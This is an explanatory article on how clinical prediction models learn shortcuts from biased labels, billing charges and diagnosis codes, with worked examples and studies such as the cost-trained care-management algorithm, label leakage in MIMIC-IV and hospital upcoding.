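# Learned shortcuts in clinical prediction models: race, billing patterns and other traces of past care

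## What is a learned shortcut, and how does it get into a clinical model?

A clinical prediction model is a program that uses a patient's data to estimate a diagnosis, a risk or a need for care. Some are short formulas that statisticians fitted to a handful of measurements. Others are neural networks that take in a whole X-ray or years of hospital notes. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of each: a regression that estimates the risk of a permanent stoma after surgery for colon cancer, and a deep network meant to detect atrial fibrillation from heart tracings that show a normal rhythm.

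Most clinical prediction models learn from records of past care, which hospitals keep to treat patients and get paid. An entry may mean that the patient was ill, but it also means that somebody examined the patient, believed the complaint, ordered the test or sent the bill. A model can raise its measured accuracy by learning these patterns of care and billing, or by learning the patient's race where the patterns differ by race. Researchers call this kind of learned pattern a shortcut. Race here means the identity that patients report and the hospital records, which is a social category and not a measure of ancestry.

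### How developers train and score a model

Developers train a clinical model on a large table of past patients. Each row holds a patient's inputs, such as age, blood results, earlier diagnoses or the pixels of a scan, and a label, the recorded outcome the model has to predict. The label might be a diagnosis code entered in the following year. The model produces a probability for each patient, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the average error across all rows as small as possible.

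The usual measure of error is the log loss, or cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded outcome. If a patient has the label, a prediction of 90% adds 0.11 to the total loss, and a prediction of 10% adds 2.30. Because the loss is calculated from the label and not from the disease itself, a model minimizes its average loss among patients with identical inputs by predicting the share of them who have the label. If 15 in 100 have it, the best prediction is 15%, regardless of how many are ill.

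Developers then score the model on patients whom they kept out of training. Three measures matter most here.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. It depends only on the ranking, so dividing every probability by 100 would leave it unchanged, as Van Calster and colleagues point out. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which the outcome occurs. The simplest check divides the number of observed cases by the number the model predicted, and a ratio above 1 means the model underestimates risk. The false negative rate is the share of ill patients whose predicted risk falls below the threshold above which doctors act. Classifying an ill patient as healthy is called underdiagnosis.

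Van Calster and colleagues calculate all of these for ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer, its AUROC was 0.91, but it underestimated risk on average, with 1.23 cancers observed for each one expected. At a risk threshold of 10%, it flagged 414 of the cancers and missed 20, a false negative rate of just under 5%.

### What counts as a shortcut

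The general idea comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real use. Its toy example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance when the shapes changed position. It had learned to classify by position because that rule fitted the training pictures as well as shape did, and nothing in them indicated which rule its makers wanted.

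A classifier trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. The network had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could predict pneumonia reasonably well by combining this with each hospital's pneumonia rate. An ordinary test could not reveal the shortcut, because the held-out patients came from the same hospitals, with the same tokens on their scans. A larger dataset does not help either if it contains the same association throughout.

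For a clinical model, a shortcut is more usefully defined as a pattern that predicts the label in the training records but does not reflect the illness that doctors want the model to assess. By this definition, using age, sex or race is not necessarily a shortcut. Breast cancer is more common in women and melanoma in people with lighter skin, so ignoring such facts can make a model worse, as Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) note in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*. They also caution that a network may carry information about a patient's age in its internal features without relying on it for its diagnosis.

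### Three routes from past care into a model

**The label may be biased.** Label bias is an error in the label that differs between groups, so a model that predicts the label well will misjudge one of them. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a diabetes risk score that predicts whether a doctor has ever diagnosed the disease. The score underestimates risk in every group, most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. This may be partly because Black patients tend to see primary care doctors less often than White patients with the same health attributes. Errors can also enter the label after the visit. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) describes labels that a language model extracts from radiology reports, with more mistakes in one language than in another. Using spending as the label for illness is another example of label bias.

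An input to a clinical model can be a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for another, such as race or hospital routine. A postcode, for example, can stand in for race. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) lists scanner artefacts, acquisition protocols, hospital workflows and demographic imbalances as sources of shortcuts in medical images. A scan can also carry traces of the patient's race. Jones and Glocker split an image into features that the disease causes and features that come from the patient's group. They define the data as unbiased if the group features add nothing to the prediction of the label once the disease features are known. Otherwise, training to minimise error pushes the model towards using the group features.

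**The record may depend on who was examined.** Developers often define an outcome by a laboratory result and count everyone without a result as healthy. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, observe that many sepsis models do this by definition. Developers include untested patients because a model trained only on tested patients might apply only to the small fraction whom doctors test. But if doctors test one group less than another at the same level of risk, more patients in the less tested group will be wrongly labeled healthy. Decisions about examination also affect the model's inputs. In one of Jones and Glocker's worked cases, two places refer patients for ultrasound under different policies, so the scans catch the same disease at different stages.

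The routes overlap, since unequal testing is one way labels become biased. But label bias is not a shortcut in the narrow sense of Geirhos and colleagues. The pneumonia classifier could have gone wrong even with perfect labels, whereas a model trained on biased diagnoses goes wrong because it faithfully learns a target that is itself wrong. Testing on X-rays from a new hospital revealed the pneumonia classifier's problem, but testing on new patients won't reveal label bias if their doctors overlook the same people, because the new labels contain the same error. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argue in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that biased data make it difficult even to assess whether a model is biased.

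### A worked example

In a hypothetical hospital, groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, and 200 people in each group (20%) have a certain disease. Doctors test everyone in A but only a random half of B. The test is always correct, and the hospital records untested patients as healthy. The records therefore show 200 cases in A (20%) and 100 in B (10%). For simplicity, no other input carries any information about who is ill.

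A model that can't tell the two groups apart has to give everyone the same prediction. The prediction that best fits the records is 15%, since they contain 300 cases among 2,000 people. If the model is also given an input that reveals the group, such as postcode when the two groups live in different places, the best fit becomes 20% for A and 10% for B.

The Brier score can compare the two models. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for ill, 0 for healthy) across all patients, so lower is better. If a share *q* of a group is ill and the model predicts *p* for everyone in the group, the score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first term remains even when *p* is correct, and the second is the penalty for a wrong probability.

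Scored against the records, the blind model gets 0.16 + 0.0025 in group A and 0.09 + 0.0025 in group B, an average of 0.1275. The model with the proxy has no penalty in either group and averages 0.1250, so it looks better. Scored against the truth, where *q* is 20% in both groups, the proxy model is worse. It is right about A, at 0.16, but ten points too low for B, at 0.17, and averages 0.1650. The blind model is five points too low in both groups and scores 0.1625. The table also includes a third model, which gives everyone the correct 20%.

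| Model | Prediction for A | Prediction for B | Brier score, records | Brier score, truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind to group | 15% | 15% | 0.1275 | 0.1625 |
| With a proxy for group | 20% | 10% | 0.1250 | 0.1650 |
| Correct | 20% | 20% | 0.1300 | 0.1600 |

The correct model ranks last when scored against the records, even though the Brier score is a reasonable choice of measure. The score is strictly proper, which means that on average only the correct probabilities get the best score. But they have to be correct for the outcomes as recorded in the test data. If those outcomes are wrong, the probabilities that reproduce the error get the best score.

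The AUROC and calibration are misleading too. Measured against the records, the proxy raises the AUROC from 0.50 to about 0.60, and the proxy model's calibration looks perfect in both groups. Measured against the truth, the AUROC stays at 0.50, because postcode is unrelated to who is ill. Suppose a clinic offers a test to everyone whose predicted risk is at least 15%. All 2,000 people qualify under the blind model, but only those in A qualify under the proxy model, so the clinic misses all 200 ill people in B. The next round of records would then contain no cases from B, which is the feedback loop that Chang and colleagues warn about.

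The proxy model's squared error is lower on the records and higher on the truth by exactly the same amount, 0.0025. This is the variance of its predictions, which lie five points either side of 15%. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) proved a theorem that explains this result. It compares two models fitted to a flawed label, one of which has an extra input. If, among patients who are alike in the other inputs, the fuller model's predictions have zero or negative covariance with the true outcome, then the simpler model has the same or a lower squared error on the truth. In the example the covariance is zero, because the disease is equally common in both groups. If the disease had really been rarer in B, the postcode would have carried some information about it and could have improved the predictions. Zanger-Tishler and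 colleagues also proved that extra inputs do no harm when the label differs from the truth only by noise unrelated to the inputs. Developers can rarely tell which case they are in, because they would need the true outcome, which their data seldom contain.

### From the example to real data

Real inputs usually reveal a patient's group only in part, so the prediction falls between the risks fitted for the two groups. If the inputs make it 80% likely that a patient belongs to B, the fitted risk is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20%, or 12%. Jones and Glocker report an experiment with eleven combinations of medical image dataset and patient attribute. They relabelled a random 25% of the ill patients in one group as healthy, trained models on the altered labels and on the clean ones, and tested both on clean data. A classifier's AUROC for telling the groups apart ranged from 0.64 for sex in photographs of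 the retina to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays. Where this AUROC was below 0.9, the altered labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as the groups became easier to tell apart.

The affected group need not be defined by race. Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, studied chronic kidney disease in 123,460 participants in UK Biobank, a large British research cohort. The odds of having a urine test in any six-month period were about ten times as high for people with diabetes as for those without it. A standard model underestimated risk mainly in people without diabetes, who had 1.55 cases for every case it predicted, compared with 1.13 in people with diabetes. Removing ethnicity, sex and deprivation from the model's inputs, which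 still included diabetes, did not change either ratio. The case counts used for this comparison were themselves estimates, based on who would have been diagnosed if everyone had been tested equally.

*The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compares medical records with a more direct measure of disease, the blood tests that UK Biobank gave every participant at enrolment, whether or not a doctor would have ordered one. Of the participants with haemoglobin in the anaemic range, 62% had no diagnosis or treatment for anaemia on record. A single low value is not a diagnosis, and a doctor may reasonably not act on a borderline one. Anaemia was more likely to be recorded in non-white participants and in the most deprived, so the groups whose illness goes unrecorded are not always the same.

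Jeong and colleagues then trained models to choose which people without a recorded diagnosis to test for diabetes, kidney disease or anaemia. Models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23% to 29% fewer people with abnormal values than those trained on blood results. For anaemia, they also scored one set of models against both the diagnoses doctors made over the next five years and haemoglobin at enrolment. Measuring accuracy on biased records can favour a model that reproduces the bias, as it did here, where the model that ranked first against the later diagnoses ranked last against haemoglobin.

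## What happens when a model predicts spending instead of illness?

The best-known case of label bias in a clinical model in actual use involves a commercial product that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had the model's scores, inputs and label, as well as records of how ill the patients turned out to be. Outside researchers rarely get all of these for a commercial model, and without them they can show that it treats two groups differently but can only guess why. The paper does not name the product, but the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identifies it as Impact Pro, which Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group, sold to hospitals.

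### How the score selected patients

Many health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra primary care appointments and attention from dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so the health system has to decide who will benefit most. Strictly, that requires estimating how each patient would fare with and without the programme. Health systems avoid this difficult causal question by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Developers then only have to predict need, which they have usually measured by cost. By industry estimates, models of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

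Obermeyer and colleagues studied primary care patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White and reported no other race or ethnicity. All were insured under contracts that made the hospital bear some of the financial risk of their care.

The model was trained to predict a patient's total medical cost in the following year. Its inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnosis and procedure codes, medications and detailed costs. The developers left race out. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified for the programme automatically. For those above the 55th, the hospital sent the primary care doctor background on the patient and asked whether the programme would help.

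### Equal costs, unequal illness

The score was well calibrated for both Black and White patients when judged against cost, the model's label. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A count of who qualified would also have shown no obvious problem, because Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold and 11.9% of the sample.

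When the researchers compared the scores with patients' health, they found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score, and higher cholesterol. Their glycated haemoglobin, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher, a difference that earlier research links to 30% higher mortality. These measurements help check the count of conditions, which comes from diagnosis codes, but they exist only for patients who were tested.

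Differences in spending on equally ill people connect the two findings. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Matching patients on the specific conditions reduced the difference to $1,144. Black patients in the sample had higher average costs overall ($8,442 against $7,540), but they were also considerably sicker, with an average of 1.90 active conditions against 1.20. They had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

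A model that predicts cost accurately will misjudge illness when one group costs less than another for the same illness. Suppose each extra condition adds *b* dollars to a patient's yearly cost, and Black patients cost *d* dollars less than equally ill White patients. If the model correctly predicts the same cost for a Black patient and a White patient, the Black patient has *d*/*b* more conditions. With *d* at $1,801 and *b* at, say, $2,000, the difference is 0.9 of a condition. Real costs do not rise in a straight line like this, but the direction is the same wherever sicker patients cost more and one group receives less care for the same illness. Predicting cost better would only reproduce the spending gap more exactly. Leaving race out did not help either, because the claims already reflected the gap, and a patient whose care cost little last year will probably cost little next year.

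Lack of insurance cannot explain the spending gap in this sample. Obermeyer and colleagues point instead to obstacles that affect poorer patients more, such as transport, child care and time off work, and to relations between Black patients and the health system. In a trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor. Their own data do not show how much each cause contributes.

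### How many patients did the score pass over?

To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers ran a simulation in which they repeatedly replaced a White patient above the threshold with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the share of qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The 46.5% figure is better read as a measure of how large the disparity was, although the paper's abstract and news reports presented it as the result of remedying the disparity. The simulation replaced White patients only with Black patients, never with sicker White patients who had also fallen below the cutoff. It also used the illnesses patients actually had in the year the score was meant to predict, which no model could know in advance. Models that the same researchers retrained on other labels selected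 far fewer Black patients than the simulation did, but still many more than a model trained on cost.

### Changing only the label

For that experiment, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. None used race as an input. The first model predicted total cost, and the second predicted "avoidable" cost, which covers emergency visits and hospital stays. The third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

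| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. The model predicted spending less well, with the group's share of all costs falling by about a quarter, from 16.5% to 12.1%. But the group accounted for about 40% more of the chronic conditions, and its share of emergency and hospital costs barely changed, falling from 18.7% to 18.2%.

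The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, keeping the inputs and training process the same. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. Some improvement was to be expected because the new index was built to reflect outcomes like the number of conditions, and the test did not examine whether patients became healthier. It does show that the developer could remove most of this disparity without using race as an input or any special technique to make the predictions independent of race.

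### Other labels with the same fault

Random errors in the label would not have caused this, since noise unrelated to race averages out. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest that researchers have paid little attention to errors in outcomes because they often assume the errors are random. Their example is arrests, which differ from actual offending in ways that are not random. Obermeyer and colleagues make the same point about policing data and about credit scores, which predict outcomes tied to income and so reflect disparities in employment and pay. They cite a 2017 paper by two of them, Mullainathan and Obermeyer, for the general claim that errors in labels often reflect structural inequalities.

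An expert's judgement can also be a faulty label. Radiologists grade the severity of knee osteoarthritis from X-rays, but patients with the same grade can report very different amounts of pain, and these amounts differ by race. Pierson and colleagues (2021) asked whether the X-rays contained signs of painful damage that the grades left out. They trained a neural network to predict the pain score that patients reported for each knee, rather than only the radiologists' assessments. The network also learned to predict 19 features of the kind radiologists look for. According to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, they used 25,049 observations from 2,877 people for training and 11,320 from another 1,295 for validation.

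The researchers then measured the average difference in pain between racial groups after accounting for severity. This difference shrinks if the severity measure captures what makes one group's knees hurt more. NIHCM's *Racial Bias in Health Care Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that the network's predictions accounted for 4.7 times as much of the racial disparity in pain as the standard measures did. Because the network worked from the X-ray, the result suggests that part of the unexplained pain had a visible cause in the knee. This assumes the network relied on damage rather than traces of the patient's race, which a scan can also contain.

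*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* treats the knee study as a new use of such models, because Pierson and colleagues built theirs to remedy a disparity, whereas earlier work had mostly looked for unfair treatment. The study is also evidence that bias can come from careful clinical assessments as well as from crude labels such as dollars, since radiologists' grades matched some patients' pain worse than others'. Patients' own reports were a suitable label because the question was about pain, but they would be a poor one for a disease that causes no symptoms until late.

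### Is cost a reasonable target?

UnitedHealth first responded to the 2019 study by telling the Star Tribune that the researchers had confirmed the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do." In a statement that Morse quotes in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, Optum called both the hospital's use of the model and the researchers' conclusions misleading. Optum said cost was only one of many pieces of information that a health system should use, and that the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient.

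In the hospital's enrolment records, patients who joined the programme made up 1.3% of the observations, and 19.2% of them were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated enrolling the same proportion of patients at each score level but picking them at random. The Black share would have been 18.3%, a difference well within chance (P = 0.83). Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each level would have raised it to 26.9%. The claims data therefore contained enough information to correct much of the disparity, but the selection process made little use of it.

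Doctors also did not pick out sicker patients in general. The people who enrolled had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions in the sample, compared with 3.4% if patients had been selected at random and 6.4% if they had been selected by predicted health. Enrolment also depended on factors other than doctors' judgment, such as which practice a patient attended and whether they lived in a nursing home, and doctors may have known things about patients that claims do not record. Even so, doctors' involvement at this hospital did not make up for training the model to predict spending.

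The stronger defence of predicting cost is that these programmes exist partly to save money. A hospital that bears the cost of its patients' care has reason to look for those who will be expensive, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that this makes predicting cost a reasonable choice. It was also normal practice in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used models, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Cost data are also convenient because they are available in many datasets and need no cleaning, as Obermeyer told Scientific American in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

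A care management programme can't necessarily save money on the patients who will be most expensive. According to the evidence Obermeyer and colleagues review, care management does not reduce spending overall. It works mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital interested only in savings should therefore look for patients with high emergency and hospital costs. In the label experiment, the model trained on those costs found more of these patients than the model trained on total cost (21.5% against 18.7%), and the Black share of its top group was 1.5 times as large. Total cost is a sensible label for forecasting a budget, but it was the worse of the two for choosing patients, even if the only aim is to save money.

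The experiment does not show which label would help patients most. Nurses cannot prevent some emergency and hospital costs, and a patient with many chronic conditions will not always gain more from the programme than one with few. Every model in the study rests on the assumption that need predicts benefit. Testing this would require comparing similar patients inside and outside the programme. The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect label because it is based on diagnosis codes, which doctors and hospitals enter largely for billing and sometimes inflate.

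### After the finding

New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive on October 25, 2019, the date of the journal issue that carried the study. They told the company to show that Impact Pro was not discriminatory or stop using it. They wrote that discriminatory results of this kind were "unlawful in New York" whether or not anyone intended them (quoted in Fox 5 NY, *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*). They objected to the use of cost as the label because a Black patient's past costs might not accurately reflect that patient's medical needs.

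The company defended the product in public while its developers worked with the researchers on a correction. Obermeyer and colleagues describe this work as an unpaid collaboration to put better measures of health into a future version. They document a successful replication and a promising prototype, but not a corrected product in use at hospitals.

Eight of the largest American health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment to Scientific American. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* quotes Mullainathan as saying it was "truly inconceivable" that other companies' models were free of the problem. This was an expectation rather than a finding, but it had some basis because models were commonly trained to predict cost.

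Obermeyer hoped developers would start auditing their models for "a parity of predictions" before using them on patients. This model would have passed an audit that only checked its scores against costs, so an auditor would also have needed diagnoses and laboratory results linked to the scores.

In KFF's June 2026 podcast interview, *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026), Obermeyer discussed how far the industry had come since 2019. That November, Runquist (2026) wrote in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI* that health systems were adopting AI faster than they were building the governance needed to detect inequity. He offers the executives who buy these products a checklist for auditing a model before purchase and sample clauses for vendor contracts. He also considers how well these measures would hold up as the federal government narrows its own requirements.

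## What do models learn from bills and diagnosis codes?

When Obermeyer and colleagues changed the label from spending to chronic conditions, they had to count the conditions from diagnosis codes. Developers commonly use these codes as labels and as inputs, and some use the itemised charges on a patient's bill. Charges and codes usually reflect how ill a patient is, but they also depend on what the hospital did and what it could bill for.

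### How a hospital stay becomes a bill

A hospital records a charge for each test, drug, procedure and night in a bed. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) lists the first-day charges for a patient with a heart attack. They include an electrocardiogram, two tests for troponin (a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle), a chest X-ray, a blood culture, aspirin, heparin and a private room with heart monitoring. Readers can guess from these charges what the doctors suspected, but the charges don't include the troponin level or any other result.

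Staff may enter some diagnosis codes during a hospital stay and revise them as the illness becomes clearer, but the list becomes final only after discharge, as Ramadan, Liu and colleagues explain in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (2025). At the hospital they studied, trained coders chose the codes after reading the doctors' signed notes.

In the United States, the codes also determine how much the hospital is paid for a stay. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people who are over 65 or disabled, assigns each stay to a diagnosis-related group and pays the hospital according to the group's weight. *Upcoding Linked To Up To Two-Thirds Of Growth In Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges* (Crespin, Dworsky and colleagues, 2024) explains that the main diagnosis determines the basic group, such as pneumonia, and the secondary diagnoses place the patient in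 one of up to three levels of severity within it. A code for acute respiratory failure moves a pneumonia patient to the highest level, which pays the most. Other insurers often use the same groups. A hospital therefore has a financial reason to search the notes for complications that raise the level, and much less reason to record those that don't.

### Predicting death from the first day's charges

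Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues wanted to know how well a model could predict outcomes from doctors' actions alone. They used a billing database covering 42.9 million hospital stays of more than one day at 973 American hospitals between 2013 and 2018. The database contains no test results, vital signs or notes.

They trained three sets of models. The simplest used only age, gender, race, marital status and type of insurance. The next added details of the admission, such as whether it was an emergency and the admitting doctor's specialty. The last added every charge up to the end of the first calendar day. The table compares the AUROC of this last set with the best results that Rajkomar and colleagues published in 2018 for models trained on full medical records.

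| Outcome | First-day charges | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of at least seven days | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

For predicting death, the model with charges achieves 87% of the full-record model's improvement over guessing (0.50). The gap looks larger when measured in errors. Given one patient who dies and one who survives, the model with charges ranks the pair wrongly 11% of the time, compared with 5% for the full-record model.

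The comparison is rough because the two teams studied different patients. The full-record models used data from 216,221 patients at two hospitals, and their developers used over 200,000 GPU hours to tune them to each hospital. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues trained their models in less than a day. Their models also had less data, since a patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m. contributed only half an hour of charges.

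Similar scores do not prove that full-record models rely on doctors' actions. A very ill patient will have both abnormal test results and a long list of charges, so two models can reach the same AUROC from different information. To find out which information matters, researchers would have to train models on the same patients with and without each kind of data, which they can't do with a billing database because it has no test results. The study is more useful as a baseline. If a model uses blood results and vital signs but its AUROC is no higher than 0.89, its developer has little evidence that it adds to what doctors already know.

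This matters most when the doctor's suspicion is wrong. Suppose a doctor orders a test for a dangerous condition and the result is normal. The doctor can rule the condition out, but a model that sees only the order will still predict a high risk. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues add that a puzzled doctor might then depart from normal care to find out why the model predicts a high risk. That care would no longer match the records the model was trained on.

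The researchers also tested whether a charge means different things for different patients. For people admitted with heart attacks in 2018, models trained only on earlier heart attack patients predicted better than models trained on everyone. The researchers suggest that once doctors have made a diagnosis, they follow a standard course of treatment, and departures from it are informative. A model trained on all patients also has to infer the diagnosis. The result fits this explanation, but a specialised model might also do better because its patients are more alike.

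Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest that the models could still be used to plan staffing, to estimate how ill a hospital's current patients are as a group, and to give patients a numerical prognosis. A manager scheduling nurses for tomorrow can use a summary of what the doctors already think. The charges become a shortcut when the model is supposed to give those doctors new information about one patient.

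### Codes from after the outcome

Many published models use diagnosis codes that, unlike the charges, did not yet exist at the moment of prediction. This is a form of label leakage, the use of inputs that contain the outcome or entered the record only after it. Ramadan and colleagues, who include Beaulieu-Jones, give the example of a patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain, turns out to have appendicitis, goes into septic shock and dies after a cardiac arrest several days later. On the first day, the record would contain only the abdominal pain. A researcher who downloads the finished record gets all the codes at once, and a model trained on them can use the code for cardiac arrest to "predict" the death.

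To test how accurate models could be using only such codes, the researchers took 422,534 admissions between 2008 and 2019 from MIMIC-IV, a free database of patients from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They trained three common types of model to predict death in hospital from the codes for the same stay. The AUROC ranged from 0.971 to 0.976, higher than that of published models that also used many other inputs from the same records.

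The most influential codes explain why. In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, brain death by 113 and palliative care by 98. Some of these estimates are imprecise (the confidence interval for brain death runs from 13 to 948). Even with precise estimates, a model that relies on a code for brain death is no use for predicting death. The other two models relied heavily on "do not resuscitate" orders, palliative care and acute respiratory failure.

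In one of these models, the code for a scratched cornea was also the 17th most important input. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that staff document such minor injuries when a patient is fairly stable, so the code signals a low risk. This is a guess, since the ranking doesn't show whether the code raised or lowered the predicted risk.

Testing on held-out patients does not reveal the problem, because their records are finished too. It would appear only when the model was used on a real ward, where the fields for brain death and cardiac arrest would be blank for almost everyone at the time of prediction. Those blanks would lower the predicted risk of death.

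Some of the 0.976 comes from codes for conditions doctors know about on arrival, such as diabetes or a broken leg, rather than from hindsight. Ramadan and colleagues did not train a comparison model on codes from earlier stays, so their experiment doesn't show how much accuracy would remain without the leak.

Ramadan and colleagues also checked how often other researchers had made the mistake. They screened studies that used MIMIC-IV or its predecessor, starting with the most cited per year, until they had 100 that built prediction models. Of these, 92 predicted an outcome of the current stay, and 37 of the 92 (40%) used codes from that stay as inputs. According to both databases' documentation, these codes are assigned after discharge. The count does not show how much each model depended on the codes. The researchers suspect that the error is at least as common in studies of private hospital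 data, which outsiders can't check, but acknowledge they have no evidence for this.

No simple filter removes the leak. American hospitals mark whether each diagnosis was present on admission, but coders add the mark after they have assigned the code, so it records a later judgement about the first day rather than what anyone knew at the time. Ramadan and colleagues recommend accepting only items that the hospital's system stored before the moment of prediction. Codes from earlier stays can also be safe, provided nobody has since edited them in a dispute with an insurer.

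### Similar blood results, different codes

Using codes from earlier stays solves the timing problem, but hospitals also differ in what they code. Researchers compared 59,298 admissions to a children's hospital in Toronto with 24,639 to one in Palo Alto, California, all between 2018 and 2022. They chose seven conditions that a blood test can define, including anaemia, low blood sugar and high potassium. For each admission, they checked whether the child had an abnormal result and whether the record contained a matching diagnosis code.

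The odds that an admission had a code were higher in Palo Alto than in Toronto for all seven conditions. They were 2.2 times as high for neutropenia (a shortage of one type of white blood cell) and 18.4 times as high for high potassium. If 1% of admissions in Toronto had a code for high potassium, about 16% would have one in Palo Alto. The rates of abnormal results were much more similar.

On average, across the two hospitals and a group of adult patients in Palo Alto, only about 20% of admissions with an abnormal result had a code for it, and about 98% of admissions without the abnormality had no such code. Doctors may reasonably leave a slightly low sodium uncoded, but the Toronto codes missed more abnormal results than the Palo Alto codes at every level of severity.

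In Palo Alto, wards with more abnormal results tended to have more codes, with rank correlations between 0.51 and 0.87 depending on the condition. In Toronto, the correlations were weaker, between 0.01 and 0.36. A model trained on Toronto's codes could therefore improve its score by learning which wards record a condition more often, even if patients there are no more likely to have it.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of payment, because the Palo Alto hospital also tested children more often, the two laboratories used different normal ranges, and the record systems may have handled codes differently. For someone who wants to use a model in both places, the size of the difference matters more than its cause. A model trained on Palo Alto's codes would predict far more cases of high potassium than Toronto's codes record. Recalibrating it would make its predictions match Toronto's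 codes, but its estimate of how many children have high potassium would still be wrong because it would reproduce that hospital's coding.

### When more diagnoses bring more money

Upcoding here means recording more diagnoses, or more serious ones, than the patient's condition supports, which raises payment. Dowd (2025), in *Understanding and Addressing Upcoding*, contrasts definitions that imply fraud with a broader one from the research organisation RAND, which covers coding a patient at any higher complexity than they would be assigned if payment didn't depend on it. Coding intensity is a neutral term for recording more diagnoses, whether or not they are correct.

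Crespin and colleagues used a broad definition to study 37.9 million hospital stays in five states. Between 2011 and 2019, stays at the highest level of severity rose from 17.2 to 24.2 per 1,000 people, an increase of 41%. The researchers expected an increase of only 13%, based on changes in patients, hospitals and length of stay. They attribute at most two-thirds of the growth to coding, since patients may also have become sicker in ways the data don't capture. The American Hospital Association told Axios that simpler care had been moving out of hospitals and that the study covered only five states (*Hospital billing practices won billions in extra payments, study finds*, 2024).

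Some codes spread quickly. Among pneumonia patients, the share with a code for acute respiratory failure with low oxygen rose from 9.0% in 2016 to 16.7% in 2019. Among heart failure patients, the share with one code for a sudden worsening rose from 2.7% to 20.6%. *Too Sick to be True?* (2026) found that nursing facilities, particularly for-profit ones, also recorded diagnoses more intensively after Medicare changed how it paid them, although some of the new codes may have been more accurate.

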